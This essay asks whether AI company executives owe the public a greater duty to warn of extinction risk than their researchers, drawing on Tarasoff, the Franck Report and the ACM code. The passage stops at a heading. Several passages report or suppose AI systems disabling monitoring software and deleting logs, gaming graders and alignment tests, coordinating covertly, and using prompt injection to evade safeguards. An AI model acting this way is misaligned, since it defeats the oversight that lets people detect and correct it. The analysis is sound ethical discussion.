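# Whether the leaders of AI companies have a greater duty to warn the public than their researchers

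## What a duty to warn is and how one person's can exceed another's

The few companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models are known as frontier AI companies, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several of the people who run these companies, and some of their staff, have said publicly that the technology could lead to human extinction. A duty to warn is a moral or legal requirement to tell people about a danger they face, in time and in a form they can act on. Anyone who believes their own work could lead to human extinction would seem to have this duty, but it is much less clear whether a chief executive's duty is greater than an engineer's.

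In September 2026 an AI researcher and the head of an AI company both warned the public within a week. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at 10% (Veiga, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). Four days after Coxon's posts, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the industry should slow down and that, without more work on safeguards, swarms of AI agents could be capable of seizing control of the internet within six to twelve months. A year earlier Amodei had put the chance that things go "really, really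 badly" at 25% (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025).

People in the middle of the hierarchy also spoke up. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The Nightly's *Anthropic researchers warn AI could ‘kill all humans’ within a decade* quoted his estimate that the chance of this happening within ten years is more than 10%, and his admission that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), his colleague Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

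The estimates alone show little difference between these people. Amodei's phrase is vaguer than Coxon's "extinction", so his 25% against Coxon's 10% doesn't prove that he is two and a half times as worried. Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had also signed the 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The danger to the public is equally large whoever knows about it, which suggests that an executive and a researcher who believe roughly the same thing about the same product owe the public the same. But only the executive can call off the next training run, which suggests that their duties differ.

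### What the duty requires

Someone out walking at night finds that a flood has carried away a bridge, and a car is coming. The walker did not damage the bridge, does not work for the roads department and has never met the driver, yet almost anyone would say that the walker must wave the car down. The danger is serious, the walker knows of it and the driver does not, and waving is easy and may well save a life. The duty weakens if any of this changes. A driver who already knows about the bridge needs no warning, and if the only way to stop the car is to stand in front of it, the walker may be entitled to stay off the road. Philosophers call a duty of this sort *pro tanto*, which means that it has real weight but that other duties, or a great enough risk or burden, can outweigh it.

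A duty to warn covers when and how the warning is given. A walker who knows the bridge is out must tell the driver before the car passes, and must say more than that the roads are bad tonight. The walker doesn't have to be certain. Someone who has only heard a crash in the fog, and thinks there is a one in ten chance that the bridge has gone, should still wave and tell the driver how sure they are. This matters for AI, where the evidence is thin. Veiga noted that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, described the likelihood, nature and timing of losing control of AI as "unusually ambiguous". An honest warning about that risk would state this uncertainty.

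The law requires less of the walker than ordinary morality does. English and American common law distinguishes doing harm from failing to prevent it, and judges have been reluctant to hold people liable for failing to help. They have generally found no duty to warn people endangered by someone else's conduct. The leading American exception is the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). Even there the judges kept the general rule, though they called it "morally questionable" and said it survived because it was difficult to write a workable rule for cases where "fifty people might fail to rescue".

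The court worked from the parents' account of the facts, which no trial had yet tested. In the summer of 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she returned from Brazil. He did not name her, but Moore could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore decided that Poddar should go into a mental hospital for observation. Two psychiatrists agreed, and Moore wrote to the campus police asking for help. The officers detained Poddar, found him rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return Moore's letter, ordered staff to destroy the copies and the therapy notes, and told them not to try to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff's parents, and Poddar killed her on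 27 October.

The court held that a therapist who determines that a patient is a serious danger to someone else, or should have by the standards of the profession, must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Warning is one way to do this. Depending on the case, the therapist might tell the victim, tell people likely to pass the message on, or go to the police. Moore had gone to the police, but the court still allowed the parents to argue that this was not enough, so telling an official does not automatically count as telling the person in danger.

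More surprisingly, the court found that the police had no duty to warn anybody, even though Moore had told them what he feared. They lacked the "special relationship" with either Poddar or Tarasoff that the common law requires. The therapists had such a relationship with Poddar, and that was enough. The ruling shows that a legal duty to warn can depend on a person's relationship to the source of the danger as well as on what the person knows. It doesn't prove that the officers were morally blameless, given what the judges themselves thought of the rule about bystanders.

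An AI company's staff are more closely connected to the danger than a therapist is, because they are creating it. American tort law has a principle for people in that position, which the *Tarasoff* judges raised themselves in a footnote. Someone who acts, and later realises or should realise that the act has created an unreasonable risk of physical harm, must take reasonable care to stop the risk from taking effect. The judges found no facts that would justify applying this principle to the police, and warned that doing so would raise hard problems of causation and policy. Those problems would be harder still for a danger that thousands of people help to create and that threatens everyone alive. *Tarasoff* is a useful example of how judges think about warning, but it would be a stretch to treat it as a precedent for AI.

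The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies argued to the court that therapists' forecasts of violence are wrong more often than right. The majority answered that the law requires reasonable skill, not perfect foresight, and that saving lives justifies some unnecessary warnings. Justice Mosk agreed only because these therapists had actually predicted the killing, and would not have held anyone liable for failing to predict it. Justice Clark dissented. He expected the duty to deter patients from seeking treatment and lead nervous therapists to commit harmless people, which would increase violence overall. *Where the Public Peril Begins* (Buckner and Firestone, 2000) reports that many observers at first considered the court's original decision, which it later modified, an aberration that other courts would not follow. It became a landmark. But Clark was right that warnings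 can harm people other than the one who gives them, and a duty to warn has to take that into account.

The judges also considered whether a superior's order could release a subordinate from the duty to warn. Moore argued that he had to obey Powelson once Powelson had overruled him. The parents replied that Moore's duty to the endangered public came before his duty to his boss. The court left the question open because the complaints did not specify the date or terms of Powelson's order or the extent of his authority over Moore's cases. It kept both men in the suit, Powelson because he supervised the treatment. In discussing Poddar's confinement, the judges remarked that it would be "rather onerous" to require a subordinate to prevail over a superior.

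### What a warning is not

Much of the argument about AI leaders confuses warning with similar acts, such as confessing. A builder who admits after a collapse that he skimped on the piers has confessed, but too late to warn anyone. An executive can also warn without confessing, by saying that AI might kill everyone but not mentioning that the company will start training a larger model next month. The public may have a claim to both a warning and a confession, but the claims are separate, and a flawed confession does not make the warning false.

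Advice differs from a warning because it tells people what to do. Amodei's remarks in September came with a plan for companies and governments, and a listener could believe everything he said about the danger but think the plan was a poor one. The two overlap somewhat, because a warning must leave people able to act. A driver who hears that "the bridge is out" needs little further advice. But when a danger is as unfamiliar as this one, people who are told only about the risk may have no idea what they could do.

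Whistleblowing means revealing wrongdoing or a hidden danger inside an organisation to someone who can act on it, usually without the organisation's permission. Coxon's charge that the two companies care more about beating their competitors than about safety is close to whistleblowing. There is a separate literature on when employees are obliged to go that far. An engineer who wants to warn the public may have to blow the whistle to do it, whereas a chief executive normally speaks with the company's authority and can give an interview.

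Finally, warning of a harm is different from preventing it. The walker can only wave, but a road foreman with barriers in the truck can close the road. If the foreman only shouts at cars, the warnings are true and timely, but the foreman has still failed. Someone who has the power to prevent a harm therefore has two duties, and fulfilling one does not fulfill the other. The Supreme Court of California also separated the two, but for a different reason. A state statute protected the therapists from liability for failing to confine Poddar, and no statute protected them for failing to warn.

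### Five ways in which one duty can exceed another

Three invented people, Hallam, Iqbal and Moss, work at the same frontier AI company. Hallam, its chief executive and one of its founders, decides what the company trains, what it releases and what its lobbyists ask for. Iqbal, the chief scientist, sees every research team's results and can influence Hallam but doesn't make the final decision. Moss, a junior engineer two years out of university, maintains the software that runs safety tests on new models and has no say in strategy. Each of them thinks there is about a one in ten chance that AI will kill everybody within the decade, but none of them has said so outside the company.

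Suppose somebody claims that Hallam's duty to warn is greater than Moss's. That could mean at least five things.

It could mean that Hallam's duty is more *stringent*, so that Hallam must be ready to give up more to fulfil it. Let *c* be the loss a person would suffer by speaking, and *k* the largest loss that person is bound to accept. The person must speak if *c* is no greater than *k*, and a more stringent duty has a higher *k*. Suppose *k* is a year's pay for everyone. If speaking out would end Moss's career but only give Hallam an awkward month with investors, then Hallam must speak and Moss may stay silent, although their duties are equally stringent. To show that Hallam's duty is more stringent, one has to show that Hallam would have to speak even when facing a loss that hurts as much as one that would excuse Moss.

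Or it could mean that the duty has a wider *scope*, so that Hallam must say more or tell more people. It might be enough for Moss to tell a manager in writing that a safety test is unreliable. Hallam might have to tell legislators and the public what the company expects its models to be able to do next year, how likely it thinks a catastrophe is, and what evidence it is relying on.

How hard a person must look for the facts is strictly part of a duty's scope, but it matters enough to treat separately. A *duty to find out* applies before a person knows anything. The county's bridge inspector has to check the bridges after a storm, though the walker doesn't. The court in *Tarasoff* imposed a limited duty of this kind with the words "should determine". The judges accepted that it would sometimes be unreasonable to make a therapist interrogate a patient or investigate independently to learn who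 the victim was, but added that at other times "a moment's reflection" would reveal it. In 1983 a federal appeals court went further and held that a therapist assessing how dangerous a patient is must consult the patient's earlier records. If Hallam has a duty to find out, "nobody told me about those test results" is a poor defence for Hallam, though it would be a good one for Moss if the results were another team's.

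The fourth possibility is that Hallam has a *duty to speak first*. Moss would then have a duty to warn only if Hallam had a fair chance to speak and did not take it. Although Moss's duty would be conditional, it could become as stringent as anyone's if Hallam stayed silent long enough.

Finally, Hallam's silence might deserve *heavier blame*. Blame depends on a person's reasons and excuses as well as on the duty they broke. If two people broke the same duty, one out of fear of a superior and the other to protect a share price, most of us would think worse of the second. Tatiana Tarasoff's parents seem to have made a similar distinction. They sued all the therapists for failing to warn, but they sought punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, only from Powelson. They asked for $10,000, alleging that he had maliciously and oppressively abandoned a dangerous patient.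 The judges rejected this claim because California did not allow punitive damages in wrongful death cases, so they never decided whether the chief deserved more blame than the psychologist he overruled.

The five need not go together. If Moss notices that a safety test has been passing models it should fail, and Hallam has not yet heard, then for a week or so Moss has something to warn about that Hallam does not. Hallam may still have the more stringent duty to warn, the duty to look for such problems, and far more responsibility if the public is never told.

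### The view that everyone who knows owes the same

On a simpler, opposing view, everyone who knows enough about a serious danger has the same duty to warn, whatever their rank, and anyone who knows less has none. A judge and a teenager who both know that a bridge is out have the same duty to warn an approaching driver. Dent (2018), in *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers*, comes close to this position when he discusses government agencies that buy AI systems they cannot assess. He argues that this imbalance in knowledge obliges whoever holds the information to be "clear, honest, and forthcoming" about it, and he does not grade the duty by seniority. He does observe that individual researchers in companies often get no chance to talk to clients directly, and suggests that they at least be open with the people who will later represent their work.

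Another argument for the threshold view is practical. A threshold doesn't excuse anyone from warning, whereas people who hear that their superiors have the greater duty have a reason to wait for them. If Moss and Iqbal both reason that warning is Hallam's job, the public depends entirely on Hallam.

The threshold view rules out less than it first appears to. Everyone who has made a promise is bound by it, but a promise to bring a diabetic friend insulin is more stringent than a promise to bring wine. Similarly, crossing the threshold gives a person a duty to warn without determining how much they must sacrifice to fulfil it, or how much they are to blame if they don't. A believer in the threshold can therefore consistently hold that whoever sawed through the bridge's supports must wade a freezing river to stop the car, while a passer-by need only shout. Even someone who insists that everyone's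 duty is equally stringent must admit that speaking out is harder on some people than on others, and that this affects who may keep quiet.

On this view, though, scope and order do not vary with rank. People who know the same things must tell the same things to the same people, and none of them may wait for another to go first. I think the view runs into trouble over the duty to find out. If only actual knowledge triggers the duty to warn, an executive can escape it by asking not to see the test results, and it is hard to believe that wilful ignorance is such a good excuse. The obvious repair is to set the threshold at what a person knows *or ought to know*, as the California judges did. But what a person ought to know depends on their job. Hallam ought to know whether the company's safety tests work, while Moss need not know what the board has heard about next year's plans. So even if the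 threshold is worded the same way for everyone, what it requires in practice depends on a person's position.

The threshold view is at least right that Hallam owing more does not mean Moss owes little.

### The ACM Code of Ethics

The clearest existing statement that leaders owe more comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for people who work in computing. Its council adopted the current Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct in June 2018. The third section states that the Code's principles apply to all computing professionals, and that "leaders bear a heightened responsibility to uphold and promote them" (ACM, 2018).

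The accompanying definition of a leader is very broad. It covers any member of an organisation or group "who has influence, educational responsibilities, or managerial responsibilities", with or without a title. Hallam and Iqbal both qualify, and Moss might too, after a summer of training the interns. The question about AI companies has more force in the narrower sense, where leaders are the executives and founders who can decide what a company trains, releases or lobbies for. But because influence comes in degrees, the broad definition suits a graded responsibility better than a cutoff between leaders and everyone else. If responsibility rises with influence, Iqbal's would fall somewhere between Hallam's and Moss's.

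Section 1.2 of the ACM's code obliges everyone in the profession to report "any signs of system risks" that could lead to harm. If leaders do nothing to reduce those risks, whistleblowing may become necessary. The ACM also cautions that careless or misguided reports can themselves do harm, so a professional should first assess the situation carefully. This section, written eight years before Coxon's posts, very nearly gives engineers a duty to speak first, because they report the risk before leaders are expected to act on it.

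Neither section mentions a duty to warn the public about extinction, so one has to be inferred from several parts of the Code. Section 2.5 requires "extraordinary care" to identify the risks of machine learning systems, and requires professionals to report any major risk to "appropriate parties". It also tells them to keep reassessing a system whose future risks they cannot reliably predict, or not to deploy it. Only section 2.7 deals directly with the public. It encourages professionals to share technical knowledge, including knowledge of a system's limitations and vulnerabilities, "as appropriate to the context and one's abilities". Section 1.7, however, protects trade secrets and unpublished research. A professional may disclose such material if it is evidence of a breach of the law or of the Code, but only to "appropriate authorities", which would hardly cover a post on X. Combined with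 section 3, these sections imply that Hallam has a heightened responsibility to report risks and to inform the public. That is a fair reading, though the ACM never states it. It concerns the scope of the duty, with some support for order, but the ACM did not say that leaders must sacrifice more or that their silence is worse.

The Code has no legal force. Its drafters described it in Communications of the ACM as "aspirational guidance" and meant its principles to apply even to computing professionals who have never joined the society, but the ACM can sanction only its members. Under its enforcement procedures, a person can complain about a member, ordinarily within 180 days, and the penalties range from a letter of admonishment, through bans from conferences or from publishing in ACM journals, to expulsion. These penalties are unlikely to matter much to the head of a frontier AI company,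 who could ignore the Code and carry on as before. The Code still has some value as evidence of what a profession considers decent conduct.

The ACM also did not say why a leader's share of responsibility should be larger than an engineer's. It observed only that technical organisations affect the wider society and that their leaders should accept the responsibilities that follow.

### Four possible reasons

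At least four facts about a person's position might supply the missing argument, though there is no reason to expect each one to support all five differences. The first is knowledge, since Hallam may know more about the danger than Moss does and so have more to tell. The second is authority, since Hallam decides whether the company builds the dangerous thing and has a large say in which employees may talk about it. The third is platform, meaning how many people a speaker can reach and how much those people believe the speaker. A warning from Hallam may change what a government does when the same words from Moss would not. The fourth is gain, since Hallam stands to make a fortune from the activity that puts everyone else at risk.

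## What leaders know and what researchers know

According to the argument from knowledge, a person who knows more about a danger has a greater duty to warn of it, and the leaders of AI companies know more about the danger from AI than their researchers do. If both premises are true, the leaders have the greater duty.

The first premise is too simple. Suppose a civil engineer stands beside the walker at the broken bridge and can explain which pier failed and why. The engineer knows more, but both know enough to wave, and it is hard to see why the engineer should have to give up more to do it. Extra knowledge matters when it changes what the driver could learn or how likely the danger seems. Someone who has seen the gap can expect to do about ten times as much good by waving as someone who has heard a crash and thinks there is a one in ten chance that the bridge is down. That is a reason to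 demand a bigger sacrifice of the first person, so knowledge can make a duty more stringent. It can also weaken a duty, since a foreman who knows that a crew closed the road an hour ago has less reason to wave than the walker does.

### The Franck Report

Physicists and chemists working on the atomic bomb made a version of this argument in June 1945. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which President Truman had appointed to advise him on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), Arthur Compton told scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago about this conclusion, and some of them formed their own committee under the physicist James Franck. Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of their report, which they delivered on 11 June.

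The Franck Report (1945) described its signers as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which "the rest of mankind is unaware", and said that they therefore felt a duty to urge the government to face the political problems of nuclear power. It predicted that other countries might have nuclear bombs within ten years and that an arms race would start in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. It suggested showing the weapon to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island before using it on anyone.

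Franck and his colleagues based their duty on the gap between what they knew and what everyone else knew. But the general danger of AI is no longer a secret. Coxon's posts alone reached more than 100 million people. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a public call for slower development, 267 of them anonymously, according to the copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A chief executive who repeats that AI might kill everyone tells the public little that is new. If Hallam's knowledge gives Hallam a greater duty than Moss has, it must be because Hallam knows particular things that the public doesn't.

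The scientists had another reason to speak besides what they knew. They wrote that scientists could once disclaim direct responsibility for how people used their discoveries, but that they now felt "compelled to take a more active stand" because of what they had succeeded in making. A bystander who knew as much could not have given that reason. The scientists also did not claim that people who knew more than they did had a greater duty, although the members of the Interim Committee had known about the plan to use the bomb before anyone in Chicago did. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) suggests that the Chicago scientists had more time and distance for second thoughts than their colleagues at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed and built. The Los Alamos scientists may have had just as great a duty to speak, but they were not the first to do so, even though they were closer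 to the weapon.

The scientists did not warn the public. Their report was a classified document for the Interim Committee, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan* (2020) explains. They doubted that Americans would approve of being the first to use the bomb if the public understood its effects, but they said so only in that report. In wartime that may have been all that duty required. Moss could do something similar by writing to Hallam. Hallam has only the board to report to, and beyond it the government and the public. So even if Hallam and Moss knew the same things, Hallam would run out of people to tell inside the company much sooner.

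### What each of them can see

Hallam sees the results of every research team side by side, and also knows the budget and schedule for the next model and what officials said in private meetings. Some dangers are visible only from that position. A tester may know that the current model behaves well, but only someone who has seen the plans knows that the next one will use five times the computing power and get half the testing time. Iqbal knows most of the technical information but perhaps little about the talks with the government.

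Moss sees much less, but sees it first-hand. Researchers who change jobs may also learn things their bosses can't. Coxon, for example, had recently seen two rival companies from the inside, which neither chief executive had.

Suppose the company gives a new model 400 simulated jobs and checks the logs for any attempt to switch off the software that monitors the model. The test finds none. While repairing a script, Moss notices that 60 of the logs are empty and that the script counts an empty log as a pass. Moss reruns those 60 jobs with a second log that the model cannot reach. In 45 of them, the model disables the monitor and then deletes the record. The true rate is therefore closer to about 11% (45 of 400 jobs) than to zero.

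Moss reports this to the team lead, who has not had time to check it and tells the head of testing that a logging fault affected 15% of the runs. The head of testing tells Iqbal that the model passed all 340 runs with complete logs. Hallam receives a slide with a green tick next to the test and approves the release. Nobody has lied and the figures are correct, but the team lead left out the one fact that mattered, that the model had emptied the logs in the affected runs.

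Moss knows the decisive fact but may not realise how much depends on it. Hallam knows more about almost everything else in the company, but this makes no difference on the day of the release. Only Hallam and a few others know that the release is due on Friday and that no other test checks for this behaviour. A good warning would need information from both Hallam and Moss.

Ordinary caution at each step is enough to cause this. If a report passes through four people, and each passes on bad news without softening it 80% of the time, the news reaches the top unsoftened only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The numbers are invented, and a real company might do better or worse. But the loss grows with every extra layer of management, and Hallam decides how many layers there are.

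The second premise is therefore true of some kinds of knowledge and false of others. Most of the public evidence about who knows what compares companies with outsiders, so it doesn't settle whether leaders know more than researchers. When Anthropic began giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, it said that it wanted to close the gap between what they understood about its systems and what the company understood (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). That is good evidence that insiders know more than even expert outsiders, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's executives know more than its engineers.

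### Not knowing and arranging not to know

Moss knows that the logs were deleted. Hallam doesn't, but may still be someone who *should have known*, if a chief executive doing the job properly would have asked why 60 runs were missing. Some areas of law hold superiors to this kind of standard. *Wilful ignorance* is worse. It means suspecting that there is bad news, being able to find out easily, and choosing not to, to avoid having to act on it. Hallam would be wilfully ignorant if one awkward memo had led the chief executive to tell staff to stop sending problems with safety tests to the executive office.

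It seems right to treat Hallam's sort of ignorance much like knowledge. Hallam avoided the memo because it might have made the release impossible to defend, and the public is in the same danger whether or not Hallam read it. One could argue that Hallam might have stopped the release on learning the truth, and so deserves less blame than someone who read the memo and released the model anyway. But a chief executive who was ready to stop would want to see the memo.

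Moss also has a duty to find out, but a narrow one. Moss maintains the script with the sixty empty logs, so ignoring them would be negligent. But Moss has no duty to investigate another team's results, and could get into trouble for trying. Hallam can ask any team for anything and is about to make a decision that depends on the answers. Hallam must also ask whether bad news reaches the top of the company, which isn't part of Moss's job. Hallam's wider duty to find out is the clearest difference that the argument from knowledge supports, and it holds even when the junior engineer knows more.

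The duty to find out has limits, because a chief executive who read every log would have no time to run the company. Hallam could reasonably be expected to let engineers report problems without going through their managers, to ask what lies behind a sample of the green ticks, and to let somebody from outside check. Asking the staff is not enough if the questions are poor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed what Anthropic had written in February 2026 about the risk from AI that automates research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR recommended that Anthropic improve its surveys of how employees use its models by changing the framing, asking more people and offering more finely graded answers. It added that Anthropic's original evidence would probably not have persuaded it that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but that later evidence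 did, including METR's own tests. So Anthropic seems to have been right, but the duty to find out concerns how good a leader's evidence is when making the decision.

### Choosing what the public reads

Amodei touched on another difference in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which announced the plan to bring in outside evaluators. Anthropic's reports on its models and their risks already run to hundreds of pages, but, he wrote, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball, who writes a newsletter about technical documentation, picked out this passage in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026).

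Whoever makes that choice knows both what the company has found and what the public has not heard. Moss may know that a test failed without knowing whether the published report mentions it, or whether another team has since fixed the problem. Readers know even less, because they can't tell from a report's length what is missing. Reviewing the August 2026 report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the company for volunteering some alarming information, but his praise assumed that it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Only people inside Anthropic could check that assumption. They are not necessarily all executives, since a senior scientist who drafts such a report also decides what goes in.

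Ball thinks that a company's account of its own incidents is bound to be incomplete even if nobody lies, because an employee decides where it stops. She gives the example of OpenAI agents that coordinated through a dormant German wiki. The public learned of this only because independent researchers discovered it. OpenAI's leaders had either kept it from the public or missed something that outsiders found.

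Publishing a fact may not be enough to warn the people it affects. Ball describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a model to cheat. Under one prompt, it tried to get around the safeguards of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in 86% of sessions. The model the researchers started from did so in at most 2% of sessions, so the result doesn't mean that the product behaves this way. But Ball found that the tool's security page for users described prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that an AI system reads) only as something an outside attacker might try, although the cheating model had used it too. The company had told other researchers that a model might do this, but not the people using the tool.

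Leaders sometimes have good reasons to withhold information. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive. The first reason fits easily with a duty to warn, because a warning that helps people build a weapon may do more harm than good. The second is weaker when the danger is extinction, but the two are hard to separate. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators deep access and then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. It said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Withholding that information might slow a dangerous race, and it would also protect Anthropic's lead.

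METR then showed how a company can keep a secret without misleading anyone. Its agreement with Anthropic allowed it to disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them, so it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. A company could do much the same in its own reports. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's first risk report, proposed a section called "Risks Not Considered" that would give the reasons for each omission. Hallam could order such a section tomorrow, but Moss could not write it.

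### Leaders who think the risk is negligible

Some leaders in the industry don't believe the warnings. Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which supplies AI chips to both OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026 he urged Washington not to fall for "science fiction" fears, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). Two months earlier, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'* (Ma, 2026) reported his complaint about chief executives who predict an apocalypse. Nvidia is not a frontier AI company in the sense used here, and selling chips to a laboratory does not entitle him to see its safety tests. Someone can therefore be very senior in the industry without being especially well placed to know about a particular danger.

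A duty to warn can't require anyone to lie, so if Huang thinks the danger is imaginary, he has no duty to say it is real. He may even feel a duty to speak against the warnings, since he believes they do harm, for instance by creating shortages of critical workers. False alarms can hurt people, as when someone diverts every car from a sound bridge onto a mountain track and a driver is killed. But false reassurance can kill people too, so a person who tells drivers the bridge is safe needs evidence just as much as one who tells them it is out.

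Huang's stated reason is that nobody currently has "any reasonable ability to create god AI", by which he means systems that could fully understand human language, among other things (TechRadar's *'Don't be a doomer'*). That may be correct, but the people he disagrees with are mostly worried about what companies will build over the next several years, and an AI system doesn't have to be godlike to be dangerous. Amodei's September warning started from an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He argued that more capable agents that were equally misaligned could do catastrophic damage. To answer this, a sceptic would have to explain why later systems won't have those capabilities, or why companies will have corrected the behaviour by then.

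Huang has also questioned the intentions of people who take such fears to governments, and suggested that they want rules that would "suffocate startups". Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI* concedes that large companies may well use regulation to protect their position. That is a reason to examine their evidence carefully, but a warning given for a bad motive may still be right.

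Suppose that Novak, who sincerely thinks the risk is negligible, replaces Hallam, while Iqbal, Moss and many of their colleagues still put the chance of extinction at one in ten. If Novak allows a one in twenty chance that they are right, Novak should put the risk at 0.05 × 0.1, or one in 200, at least. Few people would board an aeroplane with those odds of crashing. To get the figure down to one in a million, Novak would have to think there was at most a one in 100,000 chance that the staff were right. Novak would need remarkable evidence to justify that much confidence about a technology nobody has built yet.

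Novak might reply that the staff are not a fair sample, because people who worry about AI are more likely to take jobs at companies that promise to be careful. This objection has some merit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. So Novak may give the staff's estimates less weight, but the deleted logs are real no matter who found them. Even if Novak doesn't believe the risk is serious, Novak still has a duty to investigate it and to tell the public what the company has found. Novak could honestly say, "I think this risk is tiny. My chief scientist thinks it is one in ten, and these are the results we disagree about."

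### When nobody knows the probability

One objection is that nobody has the knowledge this argument assumes. Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She writes that there is no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems would try to escape human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the models to game the tests. Seeing more of the evidence may not help much. METR found that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. If the chief executive and the junior engineer are both guessing, neither may seem to have any special knowledge to share.

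They can be equally unsure how likely extinction is and still know very different things. Hallam knows which tests the company ran, which ones it doubts and which results it has kept private, and can say so without claiming to know the probability of extinction. Anthropic did some of this in its August *Risk Report* (2026), which lists among its limitations the possibility that the company's models have stronger hidden abilities than it believes. Leaders should be equally candid about reassuring results. Amodei, quoted in Lawfare, wants the search for evidence to be honest enough that it "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger".

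It should apply to personal estimates as well. Lawfare also quotes Amodei's remark in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that nothing in the essay was "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". A few months earlier he had put the chance of things going very badly at 25%. The two statements are compatible, because a person can have a rough guess without wanting to present it as a finding. But the public can make better use of a guess if the speaker also explains how little supports it.

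Some of the uncertainty is also about what the companies will do. In his November essay, Amodei argued that the risk from AI depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If he is right, a chief executive who knows what the company intends to do knows something about the risk that no engineer can learn from a test. Hallam can fairly say that nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, but Hallam does know whether the company plans to start training its next model before Moss has finished checking the tests on this one. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. The public would learn more from that promise if he said what evidence would persuade him.

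## Authority over what is built and over who may speak

Hallam knows what the company will do next mainly because Hallam decides it. That power may matter more to a duty to warn than the knowledge does. By ordering a training run, Hallam exposes the public to whatever danger the new model brings, while Moss only maintains the test scripts. But Hallam doesn't write the code, and a company needs many people to train a frontier model. If AI did cause a catastrophe, most of them could truthfully say they had played only a small part.

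### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands. Writing about government officials, he rejected the two usual answers to it in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980).

The hierarchical answer, which Max Weber defended, assigns responsibility to whoever is highest in the chain of authority. It is simple, and it seems to suit a company run by its founder. But leaders control their subordinates imperfectly. If Moss's team lead had hidden the empty logs on purpose, it would be odd to blame Hallam as though Hallam had hidden them. Leaders also readily accept "full responsibility". Thompson (2014) observes in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that a political leader who does this typically suffers few consequences, and that the search for the people who made the mistakes often stops there.

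The collective answer blames either everyone who took part or only the organisation. Both versions assign the same blame to an engineer who argued against a release and a manager who hid the test results. Thompson did not object to fining organisations, but he thought somebody still had to ask what each person did.

His own answer was personal responsibility. A person is responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it, by acting or failing to act, and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson (2017) explained in *Designing Responsibility* that the first condition only sets a threshold, while the second can make one person more responsible than another. Rank therefore matters only indirectly. Hallam is likely to be more responsible than Moss because Hallam had more alternatives and could have found out more.

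Thompson tested this view on the excuses that officials give. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is often true in a large organisation, where one employee can easily replace another. But if it excuses one of them, it excuses them all, and nobody is responsible. "I had no choice" usually means that the speaker disliked the choices. Regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they could have insisted on safety spending to match the risk. Similarly, Hallam might say that investors left no choice about training the next model, but Hallam could still have doubled the time for testing it. Negligent ignorance is no excuse either. An executive who rewards people for finishing fast should expect some of them to cut corners on safety, even without knowing who will do it or when.

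Thompson admitted that this approach has limits, because the harm from a great disaster can be far larger than everyone's individual faults put together. He therefore turned to the people who have the knowledge and power to change how an organisation works, and who can be at fault for leaving a dangerous structure in place. At Hallam's company, that means whoever let test results pass through four managers. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that philosophers have been too quick to find such shortfalls in individual responsibility, and that the problem is mostly in their methods. A more exact definition helps with part of the problem.

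### Measuring who is decisive

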